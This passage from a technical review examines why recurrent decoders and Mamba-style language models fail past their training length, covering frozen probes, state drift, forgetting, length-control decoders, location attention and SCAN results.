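
Keeping the probe frozen matters because the network's output layer is in effect a set of frozen linear probes too. It multiplies the state by weights learned from short sequences. If a frozen probe can't recover the open brackets from the state at step 2,560, the output layer may also fail to, even if a newly fitted probe could. A frozen probe's failure is therefore harder to dismiss as a mismatch between old weights and new states when the probe is for content than when it is for position, because the output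 layer must use the content but may not need the time step.

Takashiro and colleagues also tested strings with up to ten open brackets, keeping the length within the training range. They had to refit the probes because the old ones had no outputs for the extra stack positions. The proposed network again did better than the comparison networks, but this test shows only that the information was present, not that the network encoded it the same way as before. Newman and colleagues' end-of-string probe also read content on longer strings, though they don't state which lengths they used to fit it.

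All these networks are given their brackets, so their own mistakes never enter the input. For a decoder such as the gSCAN baseline, a comparable content variable would be the number of cells left to walk before the next turn. A researcher could train one probe for this number and another for the time step, then freeze both. If the time-step probe stayed correct at step 30 while the distance probe failed, the decoder would still be tracking the time step but would have lost the distance it needs to choose an action.

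### Plots drawn from short sequences

Plots of hidden states can become unreliable past the training length, much as frozen probes can. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers trained on strings with 20 bracket types. They used a method closely related to PCA to project the vectors that determine attention onto the few directions that best described the training data. They then ran the transformer with the projected vectors in place of the originals.

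The simplified model, which kept only four directions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. Its predictions often differed on unfamiliar patterns, where the original remained almost perfect. The original relied on the removed directions for these unfamiliar patterns, although they hardly mattered for familiar ones. In transformers trained on Java code, the match between the simplified and original models got worse on other programming languages but not on Java code with deeper nesting.

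A PCA plot of a recurrent decoder could also miss changes in the state past the training length. Newman and colleagues computed the axes of their bracket plots from states on the training data, then projected the later states onto them. States that pile up at the tip of a length manifold in such a plot may therefore still be moving in a direction along which the training states varied little.

Setzler and colleagues instead computed their axes from early and late states together. This avoids the problem of axes chosen only from short sequences, but the two axes cover just 33.2 percent of the variance for the baseline and 35.9 percent for Recursive Decoding. Late states that overlap early ones in the plots could therefore be far from them in the other 98 dimensions.

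A researcher can measure how much a plot leaves out at each step. If $\bar s$ is the mean of the states used to choose the axes and $P$ projects a vector onto the plotted plane, the missing share of a state's squared distance from the mean is

$$u_t = 1 - \frac{\|P(s_t - \bar s)\|^2}{\|s_t - \bar s\|^2}$$

If the average of $u_t$ rose from 0.35 within the training length to 0.80 beyond it, the plot would represent the late states poorly. Friedman and colleagues' method is a stricter check. The researcher replaces each state with its projection, $\bar s + P(s_t - \bar s)$, lets the decoder continue, and compares the new output with the original one. If the two match on short outputs but not on long ones, the plot omits something that the decoder uses past its training length.

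## State drift in modern recurrent language models

Mamba and related language models process text one token at a time with a fixed-size state, as an LSTM does, and many of them also get worse past their training length. Researchers have mostly studied this failure by measuring how the states change with position, rather than by training probes to predict the time step. The two approaches are closely related because a probe can predict the time step only if states at different steps differ.

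### A state that adds up its inputs

A layer of a Mamba-type model computes

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^\top h_t$$

where $x_t$ is the input at token $t$, $h_t$ the state and $y_t$ the output. The state starts at zero. The network computes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the current token's representation, so it can keep some tokens and ignore others. Unlike the LSTM, it applies no tanh to its memory.

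Most of the experiments use Mamba-2. Each of its layers has several heads with separate parts of the state, and in each head $A_t$ is a single number $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1. Applying the update repeatedly gives

$$h_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \Big(\prod_{j=i+1}^{t} \alpha_j\Big) B_i x_i$$

The product is the share of token $i$'s contribution remaining at step $t$. If $\alpha$ is always 0.9, only 0.5 percent remains after 50 tokens, so the state soon depends almost entirely on recent text. If $\alpha$ is very close to 1, the state keeps accumulating, like the leaky counter described earlier but with a different amount added at each step.

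### How drift makes the step readable

Let $D_t$ be the distribution of states at step $t$ over many texts. Suppose that a state comes from step $t$ or step $t'$ with equal probability, and a probe has to say which. If $p$ and $p'$ are the densities of the two distributions, the best possible probe always chooses the step whose density is higher at the observed state. Its accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2}\int \max(p, p')\,ds$$

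The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them, and each density integrates to 1. The accuracy is therefore

$$\frac{1 + \mathrm{TV}(D_t, D_{t'})}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{TV}(D_t, D_{t'}) = \frac{1}{2}\int |p - p'|\,ds$$

TV is the total variation distance. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical, in which case the best probe is right half of the time, and 1 when they do not overlap, in which case the best probe is always right. The derivation does not involve the model's output, so drifting states make the time step decodable in principle whether or not the model uses the time step.

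A linear probe may still miss the drift. Suppose each entry of the state is normally distributed around 0, with a standard deviation of 1 at step $t$ and 2 at step $t'$. The best probe can tell the two steps apart 66 percent of the time from one entry, and almost always from 100 independent entries, because their squares add up to about 100 at step $t$ and 400 at step $t'$. But the average state is zero at both steps, so a linear regression finds no relationship between the state and the step. The states of Mamba-2 models contain millions of numbers, so a suitable nonlinear probe could decode the step even if each number drifts only slightly.

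The formula also gives a lower bound on total variation distance from a probe's accuracy. If a probe tells two steps apart with 99 percent accuracy, the distance between their state distributions is at least 0.98. If a probe can tell step 30 from all the steps in training, the states at step 30 must be largely unlike those in training, though this does not show whether they cause errors.

### Unexplored states

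In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) report that modern recurrent language models do get worse past their training length, at least after long training. They trained Mamba-2 and gated linear attention (GLA), a similar recurrent model, on the Pile, a large text collection, and measured perplexity at each position. When the training sequences were too short, perplexity rose steeply past the training length, and larger models needed longer sequences to avoid this.

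An 85-million-parameter Mamba-2 trained on 1,024-token sequences began to fail on longer text only after about 13 billion training tokens, 7.5 times the amount recommended by the Chinchilla scaling rule, which matches training data to model size. The same architecture had extrapolated well earlier in training, so the recurrence itself doesn't make failure inevitable.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu then examined the states of a published Mamba-2 with 130 million parameters, whose training length they give as 2,048 tokens. The standard deviation of the state was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048. A few heads caused the increase, while most stayed stable. The standard deviation of a sum of independent contributions with no forgetting would grow by a similar factor, since it is proportional to the square root of the number of tokens ($\sqrt{8192/2048} = 2$).

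Their explanation is the unexplored states hypothesis. A model trained on sequences of length $T$ learns to predict only from states drawn from $D_0$ to $D_{T-1}$. With enough training, it overfits to these states and predicts poorly from later ones if their distribution differs.

To measure how strongly distant text affects a prediction, they define Effective Remembrance:

$$\mathrm{EffRem}_T(t) = d\big(q(\cdot \mid x_{0:T}),\; q(\cdot \mid x_{t:T})\big)$$

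Here $q$ is the model's probability distribution for the next token, first given the whole text and then given only the part from token $t$ onwards. The distance $d$ is again total variation, but now between two predictions rather than two sets of states. If the full text gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the shortened text gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the distance is 0.3.

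At four times the training length, removing only the earliest tokens substantially changed the predictions of a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2, even though text from thousands of tokens ago should hardly affect the next word. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu conclude that the model relies too much on the start of the text and has overfitted to states that follow soon after a zero state.

Removing the first $t$ tokens also lowers the step number by $t$, so a high score could come from the missing content or from the lower step number. Replacing these tokens with unrelated text of the same length would change only the content and keep the step number fixed. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu do not report this control.

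### Training from states other than zero

If unfamiliar states cause the failure, training on a wider range of states should fix it, even with short sequences. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested this by continuing the training of published Mamba-2 models from four kinds of initial state:

- **Random noise** fills the initial state with Gaussian noise of a fixed variance.
- **Fitted noise** matches the mean and variance of the noise in each head to the states at the end of training sequences.
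- **State passing** starts from the final state of an unrelated sequence, with a 10 percent chance of starting from zero instead.
- **Truncated backpropagation through time** cuts a long text into chunks and starts each chunk from the previous one's final state. The error signal that adjusts the weights doesn't cross from one chunk to another.

The table shows the effect of 100 extra training steps, about 0.02 percent of the original training, on perplexity for long text.

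| Initial state | 370M parameters | 780M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Slight improvement | Still fails | Still fails |
| Fitted noise | Large improvement | Large improvement | Still fails |
| State passing | Works to 32K tokens | Works to 32K | Works to 32K |
| Truncated backpropagation | Works to 32K tokens | Works to 32K | Works to 32K |

The method worked better the closer the initial states were to those the model reaches on long text. Training for 500 steps on 2K-token sequences was enough for the model to handle 128K-token text. State passing also helped the recurrent language models Mamba-1, GLA and RWKV-6.

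Whether training covered the states matters more for extrapolation than how large they become. The model trained with state passing extrapolates even though its state norm is higher than the original model's at almost all positions.

But state passing also changes the states themselves. After the extra training, their standard deviation stays nearly constant past position 2,048. The model may have learned to handle unfamiliar states, or it may have stopped producing them. Feeding the original model's late states into the retrained model would help distinguish these explanations, provided the two models still encode information in the same way.

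### States that keep too much

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stuffed Mamba*, argue that Mamba-2 fails on long text because it has not learned to forget. When the model looks up one token in its state, it also picks up traces of others. The vectors $B_i$ under which a Mamba-2 head stores tokens have 128 entries, so at most 128 of them can be at right angles to one another. With more than 128 tokens, the stored contributions must overlap, and the model has to let old ones fade to keep the interference small.

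In layer 38 of the 370-million-parameter model, three of the eight heads that Chen and colleagues plot retained more than 99.7 percent of the first token's contribution after 8K tokens. At that rate, a contribution would take about 2.7 million tokens to fade to 37 percent, so these heads effectively add up everything they store.

Past the training length, the mean and variance of some heads change sharply. In one such head, a few channels account for most of the exploding variance by position 20,000. Chen and colleagues measured these changes on a text made only of newline characters and found similar patterns on ordinary text. Because every token in the newline text is the same, any change in the state comes from the number of tokens processed. $D_t$ is then a single point for each $t$, and the total variation distance between the distributions at two steps is 1 whenever their states differ.

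Chen and colleagues then made the model forget more, without retraining it. One method multiplies every $\alpha_t$ by 0.9999 and every $B_t$ by 0.75. In a head with 99.7 percent retention at 8K tokens, this leaves about 44 percent of the first token at that point and 4 percent at 32K. Their other method limits the state to the last $r$ tokens:

$$h_t^{(r)} = h_t - \Big(\prod_{j=t-r+1}^{t}\alpha_j\Big)\,h_{t-r}$$

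The subtracted term is the state from $r$ steps ago, multiplied by the decay since then. This equals what the older tokens still contribute to the current state. Both methods reduced errors on long text, but the weaker storage in the first method also worsened predictions on short text.

Chen and colleagues attribute the lack of forgetting to a state that is too large for the training length. As long as a training sequence fits in the state, the model can do well without discarding anything. To test this, they trained models with different state sizes and looked for the shortest training length at which the loss stayed under control on prompts of a million tokens. The threshold rose linearly with state size:

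$$T_{\text{forget}} = 5.172\,N_S - 4.469$$

with the length in thousands of tokens and the state size $N_S$ in millions of numbers. For the 370-million-parameter model, which has a state of 12.9 million numbers, this gives about 62,000 tokens.

The fit has an R-squared above 0.999, but it uses at most five model sizes. The formula gives a negative length for the smallest model, with 0.8 million numbers, so it can't hold over the whole range. For the 780-million-parameter model, it predicts a threshold of about 95,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues confirmed only that this model still failed at training lengths below 128K, and they lacked the resources to train it on longer sequences.

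### Where the explanations disagree

Much of the evidence in the two papers agrees. Chen and colleagues also found that, as training on 512-token sequences continued, a Mamba-2 model got worse at extrapolation but better at retrieval within that length. Both papers describe the failure as a form of overfitting and report that longer training sequences help.

Induced forgetting is consistent with both explanations. Limiting the state to the last $r$ tokens removes interference, but it also keeps the state similar to one the model reaches $r$ tokens after a fresh start. If $r$ is within the training length, similar states occur during training.

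State passing is also consistent with both explanations. The sequence that produced a passed state may itself have started from one. With a 10 percent chance of a reset, a training sequence follows nine others on average, or about 18,000 tokens of text that don't help predict the current sequence, so training strongly favors forgetting. Consistent with this, Effective Remembrance fell after state passing, and in GLA, tokens more than 512 positions back (the training length) then had little influence.

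The explanations conflict over whether the training sequences themselves must be long. Chen and colleagues' formula requires training sequences of about 62,000 tokens for the 370-million-parameter model, yet Buitrago Ruiz and Gu made that model extrapolate with sequences of about 2,000. But the two groups used different tests. Chen and colleagues required stable performance over a million tokens, while Buitrago Ruiz and Gu measured perplexity up to 128K tokens and performance on some long-text tasks up to 256K.

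Chen and colleagues already carried the state from one sequence to the next during training, by default over 12 in a row. This is truncated backpropagation through time, which Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found sufficient after 100 steps. If covering more states is enough, it is unclear why Chen and colleagues still found a threshold that depends on sequence length. The million-token test may explain part of the difference, because 12 sequences of 16K tokens total only about 200,000 tokens.

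The papers also give different training lengths for the published Mamba-2 models, 2,048 tokens in one and 8K in the other. If 8K is correct, the state's growth between positions 2,048 and 8,192 was within the training range, so those states had been explored in training. Both groups saw the same kind of failure in models they trained from scratch, whose training length is certain.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Modulation*, offer a third explanation based on the eigenvalues of the transition matrix $A$. Eigenvalues near 1 let the state grow very large on long text, and those near 0 make it vanish. The researchers measured the maximum state norm of the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 on mathematical text (ProofPile) and on books (PG19).

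| Tokens | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofPile | 131 | 175 | 893 | 1,331 | 1,142 | 1,131 | 1,158 |
| PG19 | 159 | 161 | 166 | 876 | 1,241 | 1,202 | 1,243 |

The norm rises sharply between 2K and 4K tokens on ProofPile but between 4K and 8K on PG19, so the step number alone does not determine when the drift begins. A probe that relied on this norm would give different estimates for the same step on the two datasets. From 16K on, the norm barely changes, so the probe could not tell late steps apart.

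### Tests of the memory explanation

Rathjens, Schiewer and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction*, tested how state size affects extrapolation on a different task. Their networks read randomly chosen patches of a drawn character and then answered queries about what the image looks like at given locations. Training length had a large effect on extrapolation, but state size had no visible effect. This is only weak evidence against Chen and colleagues' explanation because the networks were tiny, with a default state size of 8 compared with 128 in Mamba-2.

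Another result from Rathjens and colleagues supports the idea that stored content matters. Training used up to 1,024 image patches and 1,024 queries. Performance collapsed at about 4 times the training number of patches, but not until about 16 times the training number of queries. Both kinds of token advance the step number by one, so they should do similar damage if the step number alone caused the failure. The researchers suggest that queries do less damage because they add no new information to the state.

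They also gave a network the number of patches as an extra token at the start. Its reconstructions improved within the training range and got worse beyond it. This resembles the pattern Newman and colleagues inferred for EOS, where a cue to length helps in training and harms extrapolation. Here the researchers supplied the cue themselves, although it gave the total length, not the current step.

In this task, networks trained on shorter sequences forgot faster, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found on text. When a second image followed the first, a network trained on up to 1,024 patches had completely replaced the old image after 8,192 new patches, while one trained on up to 4,096 still showed traces of it. Rathjens and colleagues conclude that Mamba adjusts its processing speed to the training lengths.

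Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, show that Mamba-2 can fail even when it has little to store. They gave a name and then a phone book to two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and asked for that person's number. Because the name comes first, a model needs to store only one entry. Accuracy still fell as the phone book got longer. Marking the right entry with the word "target" more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books.

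The cause was the gate that controls how strongly a token enters the state. When Yarden and colleagues copied the gate values for the number's ten digits from the marked version into the unmarked one, accuracy rose almost to the marked level. The reverse swap lowered it to the unmarked level. A linear probe could detect from a token's representation that it belonged to the right entry, but only after several layers, and the gate values reflected this even later. By then, many of the layers that should have stored the number had already processed it.

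Forgetting more would not solve this problem, because the phone number never properly enters the state. Yarden and colleagues did not separate phone books within the training length from longer ones, so we cannot use their result to choose between the other explanations. The result still shows that performance on long text can decline for reasons unrelated to the step number or to full memory.

How strongly later errors affect earlier states during training may also matter. In *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models*, Jiang (2026) adjusted only this in Gated DeltaNet, a related recurrent model, and left the forward computation unchanged. After training on 1K-token sequences, accuracy at 128K tokens on a task of recalling stored pairs rose from 25.6 to 41.7 percent with the adjustment, though Jiang chose the settings using the same test lengths. On another task, which applies one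 fixed rule at every step, accuracy was only a little above 40 percent but stayed nearly flat from 1K to 128K tokens, with or without this change. Running far past the training length therefore does not always reduce accuracy.

*Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) also supports the overfitting account. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, improved extrapolation in Mamba-2. Weight decay, which keeps weights small, made extrapolation worse, so not every standard remedy for overfitting helps.

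### Reading long text and writing it

Most of these experiments test how a model processes long text it is given. Perplexity by position measures the model's predictions on a fixed text, as in teacher forcing, so its own mistakes never enter the state. The tests also don't require the model to stop at the right place, which was central to the work on EOS. The heads that Chen and colleagues examined show the opposite of a length attractor, because their states move far outside the usual range.

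Copying tests what a decoder does more directly than perplexity does. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained a small Mamba-2 to copy strings of 50 to 100 tokens and tested it on strings of 300, three times the longest training length. State passing raised the share of correct characters only from 27 to 47 percent, although the same method kept perplexity stable at 64 times the training length.

Failure on long text can also be gradual. In *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026), a Mamba-based model trained at a length of 1,024 tokens retrieved 76 percent of hidden facts at 2K tokens and 22 percent at 16K. The gSCAN baseline failed almost completely just past its limit, so the same explanation may not fit both.

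### The missing step probe

Drift statistics such as the average norm do not show how well a probe could read the step from a single state. Suppose the average norm is 100 at one step and 200 at another. If the norm has a standard deviation of 10 across texts, a probe can almost always use it to tell the two steps apart. If the standard deviation is 100, the best guess from the norm is right only 69 percent of the time. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, Chen and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues do not report this accuracy for any pair of steps.

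No one appears to have published a probe for the time step in the recurrent states of Mamba, RWKV or xLSTM (a recent extension of the LSTM). There also appears to be no equivalent for these models of the frozen position probes that Hu and colleagues fitted to transformers. The closest result is in *Retrievit* (2026), which examines the vectors that models learn for tokens denoting positions. In Mamba-2, the vectors for neighbouring positions lie close together in a low-dimensional space, while transformers develop no such order. However, these vectors represent tokens in the vocabulary, not the model's state at a given step.

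Models that combine recurrence with attention provide some indirect evidence. *Jamba* (2024) and *RWKV-X* (2025) report that such models do about equally well without explicit position information, and suggest that the recurrent layers supply it. The recurrent layers don't need a step count to do this. According to *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026), gated recurrent layers give recent tokens more weight, which indicates to the attention layers how far back a token is but not how many tokens have come before.

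Researchers have read other information from these states. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) recovered intermediate concepts, such as the city in a question about a landmark, from the states of Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3. But in *Lost in State Space* (2026), probes of a small Mamba model's raw states received almost the same input for every example and always predicted the most common class. A step probe could fail in the same way, so a researcher should first rescale each entry of the state to a common variance.

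A researcher could use the published models to fit a nonlinear probe on positions up to 2,048, freeze it, and run it to 32K on both the original Mamba-2 and the version retrained with state passing. The norms that Lu and colleagues recorded suggest that the original's readings would drift upwards and then level off. If the retrained model's readings also kept rising past 2,048 while its perplexity stayed low, that would show that a model can have a readable step code and still extrapolate. If they levelled off near 2,048, the retrained model would have stopped extending the code, and its success would not show whether the code had been harmful.

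## Designs that change how a decoder keeps track of position

If decoders fail on long outputs because their state encodes the time step, a decoder that doesn't need this step code should extrapolate better, and one that receives extra position numbers should extrapolate worse. Recursive Decoding, training without EOS and state passing all improved results on longer sequences, but each changed more than the step code. Other designs test the claim by supplying the remaining length or by using the attention mechanism to track position. Newman and colleagues also proposed training the state to hide the step.

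### Supplying the remaining length

Kikuchi, Neubig and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling Output Length in Neural Encoder-Decoders*, trained LSTM decoders with attention to write headlines of a requested length, measured in bytes (roughly, characters). Their LenEmb method gives the decoder the remaining length as an extra input at every step:

$$l_1 = \text{requested length}, \qquad l_{t+1} = \max(0,\; l_t - \text{bytes in } y_t)$$

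where $y_t$ is the word just written. Each possible value of $l_t$ has its own learned vector. For example, given a request for 30 bytes, the decoder wrote "two bird flu cases in turkey". If each word counts together with the space after it, the decoder received the values 30, 26, 21, 17, 11, 8 and finally 1, where it chose EOS.

Their LenInit method supplies the length only once, by setting the LSTM's initial cell state to

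$$m_0 = b \cdot \text{requested length}$$

where $b$ is a learned vector. The LSTM then has to update the count itself, for instance by subtracting a fixed amount for each word. This would resemble the countdown that Shi and colleagues found in their copying LSTM.

With either method, the decoder can time EOS by the remaining length, so it has less need to record the elapsed step. If the claim is right, the content of long outputs should therefore improve. The two methods should behave differently beyond the training length. LenEmb has no trained vectors for the remaining lengths at the start of the output, but it does once the remaining length falls within the training range. LenInit starts from a larger cell state, and its success depends on whether the decoder can still count down from there.

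Kikuchi and colleagues did not test lengths absent from training. Their training headlines averaged 51 bytes, and they requested outputs of 30, 50 and 75 bytes. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure word overlap with human summaries on a scale of 0 to 100. The standard decoder could not choose EOS and stopped at the requested length.

| Method | 30 bytes | 50 bytes | 75 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
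| Standard decoder, EOS blocked | 14.34 | 20.00 | 25.87 |
| LenEmb | 14.23 | 20.78 | 26.73 |
| LenInit | 14.31 | 20.87 | 25.87 |

The gains were below one point, and neither method helped at 30 bytes. Kikuchi and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few examples of such strong compression, since a 30-byte summary is about 15 percent as long as its source and the training average was 30 percent. Both methods controlled length well, however. In one example with a 30-byte target, LenInit's candidate headlines were 28 to 32 bytes long, compared with 32 to 57 for the standard decoder. But these results only weakly support the claim, because 75 bytes is not beyond the training length and the decoders may still have encoded the elapsed step.

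Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2017), in *Learning to Decode for Future Success*, left the decoder unchanged and used the length information already in its state. They trained an MLP, $Q$, to predict the number of tokens remaining from the decoder's state. This is a probe, but they used it to guide decoding. Each candidate for the next token gets the score

$$\log p(y_{1:t} \mid X) - \lambda\,\big((N - t) - Q(h_t)\big)^2$$

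where $X$ is the input, $N$ the requested length and $h_t$ the state that the decoder would reach after that token. The number $\lambda$ sets how much length matters.

Suppose ten tokens should follow the next one. Candidate A has probability 0.3, and the probe predicts four more tokens from the resulting state. Candidate B has probability 0.1, and the probe predicts nine. With $\lambda = 0.1$, and leaving out the earlier tokens that both share, A scores $-1.2 - 3.6 = -4.8$ and B scores $-2.3 - 0.1 = -2.4$. The method therefore chooses B, although the decoder alone would rank A higher.

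Li and colleagues tested the method on replies to lines of film and television dialogue, with the length of the real reply as the target. It raised the BLEU score from 1.45 to 1.64. When they forced replies of 20 tokens, the ordinary search often ran out of content and repeated itself, in one case writing "go" over and over. They attribute this to early words that suited a shorter reply.

A length code in the state was useful here, which counts against the claim that any such code does harm. But the code represented the remaining length, and Li and colleagues do not report that the replies were longer than those in training. The method also chooses only among tokens that the decoder proposes, so its success does not show that the decoder uses the code.

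### Letting attention keep the place

In ordinary attention, the decoder's state has to indicate which part of the input comes next. Dubois and colleagues expected this to fail on longer sequences, because the state would have to take on unfamiliar values. Their location attention instead calculates the next position from the previous one. It scales the positions of the $n$ input tokens to run from 0 to 1 and centres the attention on

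$$\mu_t = g_t\,p_{t-1} + \frac{k_t}{n-1} + b_t$$

where $p_{t-1}$ is the average position of the previous step's attention. The gate $g_t$ keeps or drops that position, $k_t$ is a number of tokens to move, close to a whole number, and $b_t$ can shift the centre by a fraction of the whole input. A small GRU computes all three from the decoder's state. The attention weights follow a bell curve around $\mu_t$.

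In the lookup-table task, the input might be a three-bit string, three lookup tables and a full stop, which makes five tokens at positions 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the decoder has just applied the first table, at 0.25, then setting $g_t = 1$, $k_t = 1$ and $b_t = 0$ moves the centre of attention to $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$, the position of the second table. At the narrowest permitted width, each neighbouring token gets about 0.00002 times the weight of the central one. With nine tables, each move covers 0.1 instead of 0.25, but the same three settings move the attention by one token, so the decoder doesn't need a different state for each step.

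If the claim is right, the new method should keep content correct beyond the training length of four tables. It did so on the simplest version of the task, while the strongest existing attention method fell from 100 percent to zero when the input had three more tables. On two harder versions, with the tables in reverse order or with irrelevant tables at the start, the new method got at most 40 percent of outputs completely right with five tables and at most 5 percent with six. Early stopping accounted for many of these failures.

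Dubois and colleagues infer that the early stops come from a step counter. If so, the counter disrupted stopping but not content on the simplest task, so a step code does not always corrupt content. But this task is undemanding, because each output depends only on the previous output and the current table.

Ray Chowdhury and Caragea found location attention brittle. Their version copied 99.8 percent of 15-digit strings but no 30-digit ones, after training on 5 to 10 digits. They restricted it to two choices, staying in place or moving one token forward:

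$$\mu_t = p_{t-1} + \frac{\sigma(a_t)}{n-1}$$

where $a_t$ is a number computed from the decoder's state. They call this OneStep attention. Their monotonic attention can also jump forward by several tokens, because it mixes $\sigma(a_t)$ with $\max(0, a_t)$.

They tested both on a task called ReCopy, where the decoder copies each digit up to 3 once, each digit from 4 to 6 three times and each higher digit five times. For the input 4798, it starts by writing 4 three times and then 7 five times. After the third 4, $\sigma(a_t)$ should be close to 1, which moves the centre from 0 to 1/3, the position of the 7. It should then stay close to 0 for four steps while the decoder repeats the 7. The decoder only has to count to five, and the count restarts with each digit. The total number of steps does not indicate which digit comes next.

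The table shows the percentage of completely correct outputs. Inverse ReCopy reverses the task, so the decoder has to reduce each run of repeated digits to a single copy. On SCAN, the last three methods also used ordinary content-based attention.

| Attention | Copy, 100 digits | ReCopy, 100 | Inverse ReCopy, 100 | Lookup tables, length 11 | SCAN, 22-action split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17.6 |
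| Relative distance | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 19.2 |
| Location | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20.7 |
| OneStep | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 29.5 |
| Monotonic | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 29.9 | 21.1 |

If all digits are equally common, a 100-digit ReCopy input requires about 280 output tokens, while no training output could exceed 50. As the claim predicts, the decoder could write such long outputs once the attention kept track of its place in the input. But all these networks used GRU decoders trained with EOS, and their success depended on whether the attention could find the right token. Replacing the sigmoid in OneStep attention with the rounding function from location attention lowered accuracy on 15-digit copying from 100 to 6.9 percent. Losing that place is therefore enough to cause failure, whatever the state encodes.

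The gain on SCAN was much smaller, and OneStep's score there had a standard deviation of 9.5 points over five runs. Attention alone can't track position on SCAN because a command like "look around left thrice" has four words but requires 24 actions. While attention stays on those words, the decoder's state still has to count the repetitions.

### Adding position numbers

The opposite test is to add position information and see whether extrapolation gets worse. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* gives the clearest recent example, using Transformers that apply the same block of layers repeatedly but, unlike an LSTM, pass no state from token to token. The models were trained on the object-swapping task described earlier, with up to 10 swaps. With one token per swap, models without position numbers solved 90.6 percent of sequences with 11 to 19 swaps, while those with absolute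 position numbers solved 18.0 percent. Both scored 100 percent within the training range.

The claim predicts this drop. But when several words described each swap, models without position numbers could not learn even the training lengths, while models with them scored 100 percent on those lengths and 0.3 percent on 11 to 19 swaps. Position numbers can therefore be necessary for learning a task and still not help on longer sequences. In deeper models, position numbers that repeat in a cycle, and so never take unfamiliar values, gave the best average results.

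The comparison covers only explicit position numbers. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) points out that the causal mask, which hides later tokens from earlier ones, also encodes position implicitly.

### Training the state to hide the step

Newman and colleagues proposed an adversarial loss, hoping it would lead networks trained with EOS to track length in a way that extrapolates. One way to implement this loss is with a gradient-reversal layer, which *Event-Related Bias Removal for Real-time Disaster Events* (2020) uses to keep an encoder from learning which past event a text is about.

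For a decoder, the layer would sit between the state and a small network that predicts the step. In the forward direction, it passes the state on unchanged. In the backward direction, it multiplies the error signal by $-\lambda$. Let $\theta$ be the decoder's weights, $\phi$ those of the step predictor and $\eta$ the learning rate. The updates are

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\,\nabla_\phi L_{\text{step}}$$
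$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{step}}\big)$$

The predictor learns to read the step more accurately, while the decoder learns its task and makes the step harder to read.

Suppose one entry of the state is 1.2 at step 14 and the predictor multiplies it by 10, giving a prediction of 12. The squared error is 4, and its gradient with respect to the entry is $-2 \times (14 - 12) \times 10 = -40$. With a learning rate of 0.001, an ordinary update would raise the entry to 1.24 and the prediction to 12.4, closer to 14. With $\lambda = 1$, the reversed update lowers the entry to 1.16 and the prediction to 11.6.

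The predictor could fail even if the decoder still encodes the step, for example because the decoder has reversed the counter's sign and the predictor has not yet adapted. A linear predictor would also miss a nonlinear code. To test whether the step code is gone, a researcher would therefore have to freeze the decoder after training and fit new probes of several kinds.

As on gSCAN, the method could also destroy counts that the task needs. Let $k$ be the number of actions already written for the current phrase, and $o$ the number written before that phrase began. The step is then $t = o + k$. If $o$ and $k$ are independent, the count $k$ alone explains a share

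$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(k)}{\mathrm{Var}(k) + \mathrm{Var}(o)}$$

of the variance in the step. The phrase "walk around right twice" takes 16 actions. If it follows either no other actions or two, equally often, the share is 96 percent. Penalising the step would then penalise the count of repetitions almost as strongly, even though the decoder needs that count to finish the phrase.

Bracket languages would allow a cleaner test, since the correct closing bracket does not depend on the step. If the step code causes the gap in closing scores at depth 6 (0.68 with EOS and 0.98 without), a network trained with EOS and the adversarial loss should score close to 0.98. If it still scored near 0.68 even though no probe could read the step, training with EOS would have to lower the score in some other way. No one appears to have published this experiment.

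### The SCAN length split in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on SCAN's 22-action split mostly uses Transformers, so it gives little direct evidence about recurrent states. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) trains an LSTM on SCAN, but it uses the add-primitive split, which tests new combinations with a familiar verb instead of longer outputs.

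*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) compares two ways of training Transformer language models on SCAN: supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to predict each correct action, and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for the quality of its whole output. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (Noviello, Beger and colleagues, 2025) presents MIRAGE, a system that combines a small Transformer with a program that applies explicit rules. The table compares both papers' results with those of two earlier recurrent decoders.

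| System | Year | Recurrent decoder | Correct outputs, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU with ordinary attention | 2018 | Yes | 20.8 |
| GRU with OneStep attention | 2023 | Yes | 29.5 |
| Transformer trained on SCAN | 2025 | No | 13.6 |
| MIRAGE | 2025 | No | 99.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 2026 | No | 11.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 2026 | No | 23.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, supervised | 2026 | No | 18.4 |
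| Qwen-2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | 2026 | No | 22.7 |

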